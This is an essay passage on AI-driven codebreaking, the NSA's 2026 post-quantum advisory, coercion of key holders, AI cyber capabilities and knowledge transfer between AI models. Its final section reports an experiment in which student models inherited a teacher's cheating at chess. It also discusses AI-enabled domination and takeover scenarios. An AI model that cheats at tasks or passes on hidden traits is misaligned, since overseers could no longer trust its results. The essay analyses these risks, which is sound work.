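Claude made larger gains on some less-studied symmetric ciphers. The best earlier attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic reports that Claude's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Claude also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the Serpent cipher. Neither attack threatens the full version of its cipher, but the results suggest that the safety of symmetric ciphers depends on spare rounds and years of scrutiny, which some ciphers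 have not had.

Two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES result was correct. Green calls checking results the new bottleneck, because AI models produce many that look right but are wrong. This bottleneck will slow researchers more than spies, who can test a practical attack by seeing whether it recovers a key.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 6 October OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some of the world's leading cryptographers were worried about what such a model might do to codes. Later that month, an OpenAI model disproved one of the best-known hardness assumptions in computer science.

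The assumption concerns 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. Each puzzle has n variables that can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to choose values that satisfy every condition. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Better methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of n, but in 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no method can get that fraction below some fixed value greater than zero.

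OpenAI's refutation, released on 26 October, gives a method that takes 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal Claude model found the core method without human help.

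This does not put real keys within reach. An attacker can turn the search for an AES key into a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle needs a variable for roughly every logic gate in the cipher. A circuit for AES with a 128-bit key has over 30,000 gates, so n is at least 30,000 instead of 128. Three exponents that all count as o(n) give very different results:

- If the exponent is n/log₂n, the attack takes about 2²⁰¹⁷ steps, which is far worse than trying every key.
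- If it is √n, the attack takes about 2¹⁷³ steps, which is still worse.
- If it is the cube root of n, the attack takes about 2³¹ steps, which a laptop could manage.

So "2^o(n)" alone does not show whether AES is safe. It also omits constant factors and describes only what happens as n grows without limit. It does not settle whether P equals NP either, because 2^√n, for instance, fits this description but eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

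The result does imply, in theory, that if a family of codes uses a number of gates proportional to the key length, some attack must eventually beat trying every key by a growing margin. Users can tolerate this, as they already do with RSA, whose keys are so long because the best factoring methods have for decades taken fewer than exponentially many steps.

The refutation matters more as evidence that widely trusted assumptions can be wrong. Many researchers had considered the hypothesis safe enough to build on, but two companies' models independently disproved it within weeks. That is a reason to be somewhat less confident in any code that is trusted because experts have long believed its underlying problem is hard.

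### The warnings of November and December

On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. They caused alarm, but *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers found them interesting and no threat to any code in use. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) describes the result as a "galactic quantum attack". Computer scientists call a method galactic if it outperforms others only on inputs too large to occur in practice, and this one would also need a quantum computer.

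Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, told owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA said in a press release, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some codes in use. In a separate statement, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice, and British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed.

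On 3 December NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would set earlier dates for retiring older ones. Soghoian points out that NIST's statement of confidence referred to the research Anthropic had reported, apparently the published lattice papers, and that it is unclear whether it also covered the secret findings.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI addressed those findings in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the mathematics and had "always existed". They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name the affected codes or disclose their methods. They said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum codes in the first half of 2027,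 instead of several years later.

### Which codes have the weakness

No official statement names the codes, but the NSA's advice contains clues. The agency tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, and accepts RSA as a stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a quantum method would be no great threat without a large quantum computer. The suspect curves include P-256 and Curve25519, which protect much of the traffic on the web and in messaging apps.

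Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, finds this inference weaker than it looks. Earlier NSA guidance recommended P-384 and long RSA keys, so the new advice would probably include the same choices even if no one had found an attack. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi makes a similar point in a post summarised in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026).

Other evidence comes from people who have information they can't fully share, or who cite such people. Schneier (2026) wrote in an update to *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects both RSA and elliptic curves, but the Financial Times reported that RSA is safe from it. Google plans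 to stop trusting P-256 keys from the authorities that certify websites in its Chrome browser on 15 March 2027. This evidence makes a weakness in 256-bit curves likely, but nobody has published how large it is.

Cryptographers call a code broken if any attack takes fewer steps than expected, so the size of the reduction matters. Attacking a 256-bit curve is supposed to take 2¹²⁸ steps. The table shows how long various attacks would take on a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second.

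| Steps the attack needs | Time |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | 14 days |
| 2⁶⁴ | 18 seconds |

All but the first would count as a break. Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" may have been a careful choice of words for an attack that is barely practical, so only a few organisations can afford it. If he is right, the attack would temporarily give large powers an advantage over everyone else.

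Some defences against central power depend on these curves. Cannon, for instance, recommends blockchains as protection against a singleton. Bitcoin holders prove ownership with signatures on a 256-bit curve, so anyone who could work out their private keys could spend their coins. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the NSA's announcement. Tsai's page also quotes a report that four wallets, untouched for nearly 17 years, each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure addresses.

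### The pause in research

Press reports say AI companies have stopped looking for further weaknesses. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported on 30 November that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff not to use AI on problems whose solutions might break codes. According to an extract on int08h, he listed factoring, discrete logarithms, lattices and logic puzzles like 3-SAT, and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

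On 6 December, Reuters reported that, according to two unnamed people, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The sources also said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

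Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how people do such work and who sees the results. His remark supports the claim that the government has a say, but does not show who asked for the pause.

The joint statement says that the companies have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help develop new attacks. It does not mention a pause, and it endorses a warning by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

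### What defenders can do

The simplest defence against a better attack is a longer key, which works as long as the number of steps the attack needs still grows exponentially with key length. If a new attack reduces the steps needed to break an n-bit key from 2ⁿ to 2^(n/2), users can restore the original security by doubling n. This adds about 40 per cent to the work of encrypting with AES, but it removes most of the reason for using HAWK.

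Longer keys are an impractical defense against an attack if the number of steps it takes grows only as a fixed power of the key length. If breaking an n-bit key took n³ steps, users who wanted to force an attacker to take 2¹²⁸ steps would need a key of about seven trillion bits, or roughly 870 gigabytes. They would have to switch to a different encryption method instead.

Many users are already switching to post-quantum standards. The main new ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, and both rely on lattice problems instead of factoring or elliptic curves. The NSA's haste surprised Schneier because the post-quantum codes are relatively new. One safeguard is a hybrid, in which two parties agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then combine the two into a single key. An attacker has to break both methods to get the key. The NSA had discouraged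 hybrids, but its December advice allows them, which Valsorda takes as a sign of urgency.

Signatures are harder to replace than key exchange. A browser that accepts both old and new signatures is only as safe as the old ones, since a forger will choose the weaker kind. Operators therefore have to remove every old key that anyone still trusts, which can take years in equipment that nobody regularly updates.

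Switching to lattice-based encryption helps only if it is secure. Valsorda finds it reassuring that AI companies have evidently been trying to break it and had found nothing better than a purely theoretical result. That is reasonable evidence about the models of late 2026, but weaker evidence about later ones. It will also soon be out of date if the companies have stopped looking.

AI can help designers as well as attackers. NIST's competition is meant to find weaknesses before a scheme is deployed, as Claude did with HAWK. Green thinks this is about the best time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is already choosing new public-key codes, unless AI undermines all the candidate problems or we live in Minicrypt. For symmetric ciphers, defenders can add rounds. If AI breaks 9 of AES's 10 rounds, a 20-round version would require about twice as much computation from users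 and give attackers a far harder problem.

These replies depend on the defenders' AI being about as good as the attackers'. If one side has a much stronger model, its opponents may adopt a code that passed every test they could run but that the stronger model can break. Only information-theoretic methods, which require large amounts of shared key, would remove that worry entirely.

### Why recorded traffic stays exposed

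None of this protects messages that an eavesdropper has already stored. In the toy key exchange, an eavesdropper who recorded 8, 19 and the encrypted message needs only a fast method for discrete logarithms to read it. If one becomes available ten years later, she can work out the secret 6, then the shared key, then the message, even if the users have since changed codes.

Many systems pick fresh secrets for each conversation and delete them afterwards. This stops someone who later steals a device from reading old messages, but it does not protect against a mathematical attack that recovers the deleted secrets from recorded traffic. By contrast, a forged signature is useful only while somebody still trusts the old key.

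The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for estimating the danger. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the number of years until users finish changing codes, and z the number of years until an attack becomes practical. If x + y is greater than z, some messages will be exposed for up to x + y − z years. With 20 years of secrecy, one year of migration and five years until an attack, the exposure lasts up to 16 years.

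The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. A would-be ruler who decrypted such an archive might learn who organised past resistance and who helped them, which could remain useful as long as those people are alive. But the ruler would not learn from it what they decide after changing codes.

### Exclusive access to codebreaking

Long before these events, *The importance of open-source cryptography for Singleton prevention* argued that codebreaking could be the main route to domination. Its author assumed that many competing powers would soon have human-level AI, so no one could win through AI alone. The remaining danger was that one power alone would learn to crack keys, which would let it read its enemies' messages while protecting its own. Outsiders would struggle to detect this research because it requires no factories. Unlike nuclear weapons, codebreaking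 would become less dangerous if everyone had it, because people would stop relying on the weak codes. The author therefore wanted research on codes, and mathematical knowledge in general, to be as open as possible.

Commenters raised several objections. One pointed out that users can combine existing ciphers and lengthen their keys as insurance against mathematical advances. Another noted that armies can distribute one-time pads through their chain of command. Someone cited a consensus that the Allies would probably have won the Second World War without codebreaking. Others expected a powerful AI to steal keys from devices or to win with robots and engineered viruses. One said a policy of openness would fail if a single group kept its discoveries to itself.

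The events of 2026 fit the post's account of how the danger would arise. AI found weaknesses in codes that protect ordinary people, and only a few organisations knew the details. Combining ciphers and using longer keys protected symmetric codes better than public-key ones. Most internet users had not combined different public-key codes in advance, and they now have to replace the ones they use in a hurry.

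The events fit the prediction of exclusive control less well. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, and both told the US government, which warned the public that a problem existed. Someone who wanted to exploit a secret attack would not urge the victims to change their codes. There is also no public evidence that anyone has used the findings to read messages.

Wang suspects that the NSA has known of a weakness in 256-bit curves since at least 2015, when it dropped P-256 from its list of approved codes. The agency may have had other reasons to prefer larger curves, and Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say. If Wang is right, one government had exclusive access for about eleven years. That would support the post's fear of secret codebreaking, but it would also suggest that such access isn't enough for domination, because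 the United States had powerful rivals throughout.

Exclusive access may end much sooner when AI does the mathematics. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that lag applies to codebreaking, a Chinese laboratory could find the same weaknesses several months before Anthropic and OpenAI finish changing their own codes, and those two companies are moving faster than most. Several powers could then read the old codes at once. Soghoian told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The post's remedy of full openness would hasten this, since publishing the method today would give it to every attacker before most users could switch.

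## Whether secrets protect anyone against force and theft of keys

Even a perfect code protects a message only between the device that encrypts it and the device that decrypts it. The writer and the reader both see the plain text, and both need keys that somebody could steal. A ruler can also arrest the people who sent the message without reading it.

### One message from writer to reader

Suppose a dockworker messages a colleague "Strike on Monday" from her phone, using an app whose encryption nobody can break.

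| Stage | What a ruler might get there | What encryption does |
|---|---|---|
| The writer | The plan, from an informer or by threats | Nothing |
| Her phone | The text as she types it, and her key | Protects stored messages while the phone is locked |
| The app and its updates | The text, if the maker ships altered code | Nothing, though signatures stop outsiders from faking an update |
| The chips | The key, if someone tampered with them before sale | Nothing |
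| The network | Who wrote to whom, and when | Hides the text |
| The colleague's phone | The text, the key and any backup | Protects stored messages while the phone is locked |
| The colleague | The plan | Nothing |

Police and spies have long targeted the weak stages. In 2013 the FBI wanted the encrypted laptop of Ross Ulbricht, who ran an anonymous drug market much like the ones May had predicted. Agents waited until he had unlocked it in a San Francisco library, distracted him with a staged quarrel and grabbed it. From 2018 to 2021 the FBI secretly ran ANOM, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. The phones sent investigators a copy of every message, about 27 million in total. While American and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss firm Crypto AG, it sold cipher machines with deliberately weakened codes to governments around the world.

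An attacker learns less at the network stage, but may still learn enough to act on. If thirty dockworkers exchange messages with the same woman the night before a strike, the police can guess whom to arrest. Tools such as Tor pass traffic through several relays so that no single relay can identify both sender and receiver, but someone who watches both ends of the connection can often link them by the timing of the traffic.

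These risks grow with the size of the group, because one compromised phone exposes everything its owner can read. If each phone has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 4 per cent for two people. It rises to about 50 per cent (1 − 0.98³⁴) for a coalition of 34, the number of rivals needed to outweigh the ruler in the earlier example.

### Bodies, land and factories

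The broader objection to the cypherpunks is that encryption protects information, while power also depends on physical control of people, land, energy and factories. An army can seize a power station without decrypting its operators' messages.

Assange raised this objection himself, recalling that a soldier with a sword killed Archimedes and writing that an armed militia could seize the internet's cables and servers just as easily. People in the encrypted regions he imagined, free of state control, would also have to eat and sleep in the physical world. Perfect encryption could keep a group's plans for a farm secret, but it could not hide the farm from a satellite or defend it from soldiers.

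Some valuable things are information, such as a weapon design, a bitcoin or the trained parameters of an AI model. Encryption can keep these from a thief who seizes the computer that holds them. Digital locks can also make a stolen machine useless. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and shipped some of it to Chechnya. The thieves couldn't start it because the dealer had locked it remotely, but they could still sell it for parts. Locks like these reduce what a conqueror gains, which may deter an attack, but they don't return what the conqueror took.

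### Forcing people to hand over keys

The cypherpunk reply is Assange's remark that force cannot solve a mathematical problem. He also made the stronger claim that a state using unlimited violence "cannot violate the intent of individuals to keep secrets". This is true only as long as the individuals keep that intent. Violence can change it, and a torturer who gets the key from a prisoner doesn't have to solve the mathematical problem.

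Keys are unusually easy to extract by torture because the interrogator can test a key at once and so knows whether to stop. If a prisoner invents a name or a meeting place, the interrogator might need weeks to find out.

People sometimes refuse to unlock their data even when jailed for it. In 2015 a US court jailed a former Philadelphia police officer for refusing to unlock two hard drives, and an appeals court freed him more than four years later with the drives still locked. British law allows up to two years in prison for refusing to hand over a key, or five in national security cases. A determined person can outlast a government that obeys legal limits, but this is little evidence that they could resist one willing to threaten their children.

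Assange's book also reports that US agents repeatedly detained Jacob Appelbaum, a developer associated with WikiLeaks, at the border. They searched him and seized his equipment, but never charged him. They were going after the endpoints, meaning the people and devices that might hold keys, though the book doesn't say whether they got any.

Coercion is slow, which is a great disadvantage for a ruler. If 10,000 police interrogators could each force one person a week to give up a key, they would need about 96 years to get through a country of 50 million. The ruler could read the same country's unencrypted traffic by tapping a few cables. So although encryption cannot protect any particular person from a determined ruler, it can protect most people from a ruler who doesn't know whom to interrogate.

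### Shared keys and deniable encryption

Sharing a key among several people makes coercion harder, because no single person can give it up. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. In a toy version, three people hold shares, and any two of them can recover the key. Arithmetic wraps around at 11, as hours on a clock do at 12. The key is 7. The owner picks a random number, 3, and computes 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3. The three holders get the results, 10, 2 and 5, one each. The first two holders can subtract 10 from 2, which gives 3 after wrapping around, and then subtract 3 from 10 to get 7. The first holder alone knows only that the key plus some random number makes 10, which fits all 11 possible keys equally well.

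This helps less the more holders the ruler can reach. Suppose any three of five holders can recover a key, and the ruler has the same independent chance of capturing each holder and forcing them to give up their share.

| Chance of breaking each holder | Chance of getting the key |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% |

Sharing a key is much safer than trusting one person with it when the ruler is weak, but more dangerous when the ruler can force most people to give up their shares, because five targets give the ruler more chances. Shared keys therefore work best when some holders live beyond the ruler's reach, but under a singleton nobody would. The ruler can also destroy the secret by killing three of the five holders, since the remaining two cannot recover it.

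Deniable encryption lets a prisoner surrender a decoy secret in place of the real one. Assange helped write an early example, a file system called Rubberhose, named after the rubber hoses interrogators use for beatings. It could store several sets of files on one disk, each with its own passphrase, and make unused space look the same as hidden files. A prisoner could give up the passphrase to some harmless letters and deny that the disk held anything else.

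But the interrogator also knows how Rubberhose works. A prisoner who has surrendered every passphrase can't prove it, so a brutal interrogator has no clear reason to stop. Deniability is more useful against a court, which needs evidence of hidden files before it can punish someone for withholding them. It doesn't protect anyone if the ruler has already compromised the computer and watched its owner open the hidden files.

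A third approach is to put the key where nobody can reach it yet. Brunton describes two of Assange's ideas. In one, space probes pass a stream of key material between them, so that it exists only in transit. In the other, the owner locks the secret in a puzzle too hard for present computers but not for future ones. Assange conceded that nobody could predict computing costs well enough to do this over long periods. A puzzle that Ron Rivest published in 1999 shows the difficulty. It was meant to take about 35 years, but a Belgian programmer solved it in 2019 after three and a half years of computing on an ordinary processor.

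### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Interrogators can question only a few people at a time, but software that breaks into phones could reach millions. If AI makes such software cheap, encryption becomes a much weaker defence against mass surveillance. A commenter on *The importance of open-source cryptography for Singleton prevention* suggested keeping important systems offline. This is sensible for a missile base but harder for people who need to communicate in order to organise.

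Alarm about AI and endpoints grew in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the weakness in HAWK. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, the software people use to read and write their messages.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them (turning a known flaw into a working attack), two skills that such reports tend to mix. On Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

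The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in computing credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantage in finding flaws was that people wasted less time on false alarms.

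Tests on whole networks also gave mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI notes that the model completed one of the institute's hardest simulations in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. But the technology journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

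A simple model shows why better tools could help either side. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that would each let an attacker in. The defender fixes each one with probability d, and the attacker independently finds each one with probability a. The chance that the attacker has at least one unfixed flaw is:

1 − [1 − a(1 − d)]¹⁰⁰

| | Defender fixes 90% | Defender fixes 99% | Defender fixes 99.9% |
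|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds 10% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| Attacker finds 50% | 99% | 39% | 5% |

An attacker with a new tool gains a lot if defenders have fixed only 90 per cent of the flaws. But if both sides use the tool and the defenders fix 99.9 per cent, they are safer than at the start, when the attacker found only 10 per cent. Programs have a finite number of flaws, and curl is some evidence that defenders can remove most of those that current AI can find. However, this model is too favourable to the defender in one way, because an attacker with a much better AI will tend to find exactly the flaws that the defender's AI missed.

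Fixes also have to reach users, and much old equipment never gets them. Epoch AI expected that wide access to such models would force people to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations warned that only months were left to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*). They made no commitments and set no deadlines. By then, attackers had already hit US water systems using what appeared to be an AI-written script.

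Who gets the tools first also matters. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that Anthropic at first limited Mythos to a few major technology companies. This gave the makers of common software a head start on fixing it, which also helps their users. But it made ordinary people's safety depend on what those companies chose to fix.

Cryptographic software can implement sound mathematics incorrectly. In June 2026 the Zcash digital currency project disclosed such an error. Its software had left out a condition in the check that stops people from spending the same coin twice. The software company Axiom says an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit coins, when the currency was worth $8 billion. The flaw went unnoticed through four years of testing and audits before a security researcher found it with one of Anthropic's models.

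Ordinary tools often miss logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own implicit rules without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using AI to look for them, and the simplest methods worked best. This helps small teams of attackers as much as small teams of defenders.

### What machine-checked proofs can guarantee

Formal verification is the one option defenders have that attackers can't match. It means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input. If the proof covers the right property, no attacker, however intelligent, can find a flaw of that kind. Another commenter on the post about open cryptography had recommended open verification tools as a way to make networks secure.

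Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse) in a few weeks. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed random data into a program to see whether it crashes, and turned each into a statement about all data up to a certain size.

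EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved the test program exits normally for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), but a small, trusted program called a proof checker went through every step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs, including one that could make a common library, libexpat, write past the end of its allotted memory.

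The proofs cover only 239 specific entry points to the libraries, and only programs that do one thing at a time on an idealised RISC-V processor. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with different supporting code. The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves correctly, so they don't apply to a chip that someone has tampered with. They rule out crashes but not leaks of secrets, so a library could pass every check and still send the user's key to a stranger.

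Other researchers are already working on ordinary processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete run of a program on x86, about six weeks after the project began. The standard x86 code is much more complicated than the RISC-V code. Its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions on the chip Leip used, compared with 14 on RISC-V. The proof assumes, among other things, one specific model of processor and no interference from outside the program.

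Murray and van Oorschot point out in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of security proofs, that a proof remains valid only if people use the software in ways that satisfy such assumptions. Proven code may have no guarantee at all when it runs on a different chip. A partial proof still saves work. Cryspen, a company that makes verified cryptographic software, argues in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that ruling out whole classes of bugs lets reviewers concentrate on the unproved parts.

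If this work continues, the software on a phone could become almost as hard to attack as the code that protects its messages. The ruler would then lose the easiest way to read everyone's messages at once, but would still have informers, tampered chips, contact records and interrogators.

### How encryption helps the stronger side

A would-be ruler can use the same codes and proofs, and their most valuable use may be to hide preparations. Suppose a power needs 90 days to prepare an attack, and its rivals need 60 days to form an alliance. If the rivals discover the plan on day 20, they finish with ten days to spare, but if encryption hides it until day 40, they finish ten days too late. Large preparations are hard to conceal completely because new factories and power lines show up in satellite pictures, though an attack that is mostly software leaves fewer traces.

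Digital signatures help a ruler command an army. A human army relies on officers who recognise their superiors and may refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Robot soldiers could check the signature on each order and obey, and no rebel could forge an order to stand down. Governments already use codes to control weapons. In the 1960s the United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe so that a thief or rogue officer could not detonate one without a code from higher command.

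A stronger party can also lock people out of their own systems. In May 2021 criminals encrypted files on the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down its pipeline for several days and paid about $4.4 million for a key. Assange's remark about force and mathematics applied here to the victims, since no army could have decrypted their files. A ruler could lock a disobedient city out of its power station, tractors and cars if they ran only software that the ruler had signed.

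The ruler's own keys are then worth stealing. A month after the pipeline attack, the FBI took back about half of the ransom using the key it had obtained to the criminals' digital wallet. Someone who stole the key to a robot army could command the army. The ruler could guard against this by splitting the key among five generals so that any three could use it, but those three could then give orders without the ruler.

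## Whether AI systems can pass on knowledge without loss

Premise 2, that knowledge is lost or delayed when it moves between minds, fits people well because they pass on what they know through speech, writing and example. It fits AI less clearly, because an AI model is a file of numbers that any computer can copy. If AI systems could share everything they learn, one system could absorb the discoveries of all its parts, and the second half of the case against domination would fail for AI.

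### How fast knowledge can move

*Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on working memory, puts the information rate of speech at 35 to 40 bits per second, in line with Coupé and colleagues' figure of 39. Languages differ little in this rate because speakers of languages with more information per syllable produce fewer syllables per second.

Most of an AI model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up 8 × 10¹² bits.

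| Channel | Bits per second | Time to send the model |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39 | about 6,500 years |
| Home broadband | 100 million | 22 hours |
| Fast data-centre link | 100 billion | 80 seconds |

These figures compare how fast channels carry data, which doesn't determine how much the receiver learns. A file of a trillion random bytes would also take 80 seconds to send, and the receiver would learn nothing from it. Real models contain uninformative bits too. An engineer could put the neurons in a layer of 4,096 in any order without changing what the model does, as long as their connections moved with them. Specifying the order used in the file takes about 43,000 bits that contain no knowledge.

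Speech achieves a lot with few bits because the listener already knows so much. "The bridge is out" takes less than a second to say, and a driver who knows the area can replan a journey from it.

These qualifications do not close the gap between speech and the data-centre link. If only one bit in a million of the model mattered, a speaker would still need 57 hours to recite the useful part, while the link would send it in less than a thousandth of a second.

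### Exact copies

Copying an AI model's weights loses nothing, so the copy has every skill of the original, including tacit ones. A computer can check that the two sets of weights are identical. The receiver needs suitable chips and software to run the model but doesn't need to learn anything.

However, copying does not combine what different models know. If a company runs a thousand copies of a model and lets each one keep learning from its own customers, it soon has a thousand different models. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) compared networks that began as identical copies and found that their further training was highly sensitive to small differences. If the company copies one of the thousand over all the others, it spreads what that model learned and erases what the others learned. It could instead save all the customer records and train a single model on them, but that is expensive, and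 the cheaper ways of combining knowledge all lose some of it.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It doesn't require the teacher's weights, so an outsider can distill the teacher by sending it questions and training the student on the answers.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the written reasoning of three commercial teacher models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This raised the student's score on a set of school word problems from 0.76 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. A student trained only on questions and final answers reached 3.4 per cent, so nearly all the gain came from the reasoning. On harder competition problems, training on the reasoning raised the score from 1 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent, but training on questions and answers alone raised it to 11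 per cent. The teachers' reasoning therefore transferred well only on the easier problems.

Hiding a model's word probabilities gives a developer little protection against distillation if the developer still sells the model's text. Before a model writes each word, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and developers often reveal only the few highest. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher model's mathematical ability a student model could recover. A student that saw only the top probabilities recovered 12 per cent. One that saw all of them learned to match them almost perfectly but recovered only 56 per cent. A student trained on text that the teacher had generated recovered 96 per cent.

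One student can also learn from several teachers. In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), five commercial models scored 10,000 documents to predict which parts readers would pay attention to. A student with 8 billion parameters kept 90 per cent of the five models' joint advantage over a simple baseline, and one with 150 million kept 63 per cent. The study tested one narrow task, and a student that learns one skill well may learn little else. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) calls distillation a "lossy projection" because a student can match its teacher's headline score but lose other abilities that made the teacher reliable.

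Specific facts are among the knowledge most likely to be lost in distillation. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that students learned their teachers' general abilities but not most of the individual examples that only the teacher had memorised. For many purposes this is an improvement. In one experiment in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), distillation made a student 0.3 per cent worse at predicting text like its training data but 1.6 per cent better on other text. Hayek's local knowledge, however, consists of specific facts, such as which depot has a leaking roof, so a ruler who relied on distillation might lose the knowledge that Hayek said a centre would lack.

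### Hidden traits

Student models can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment. Researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often said cats.

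The usual explanation is that the teacher and the student started with the same weights. The instruction to love cats slightly changes the numbers the teacher generates. A student with the same weights can most easily imitate those numbers by shifting its weights in a similar direction, which also increases its preference for cats.

Models can pass on skills this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words with 95.2 per cent accuracy. They then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated questions, and the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. In another test, a teacher that cheated at chess wrote only lists of numbers, and students trained on those lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model.

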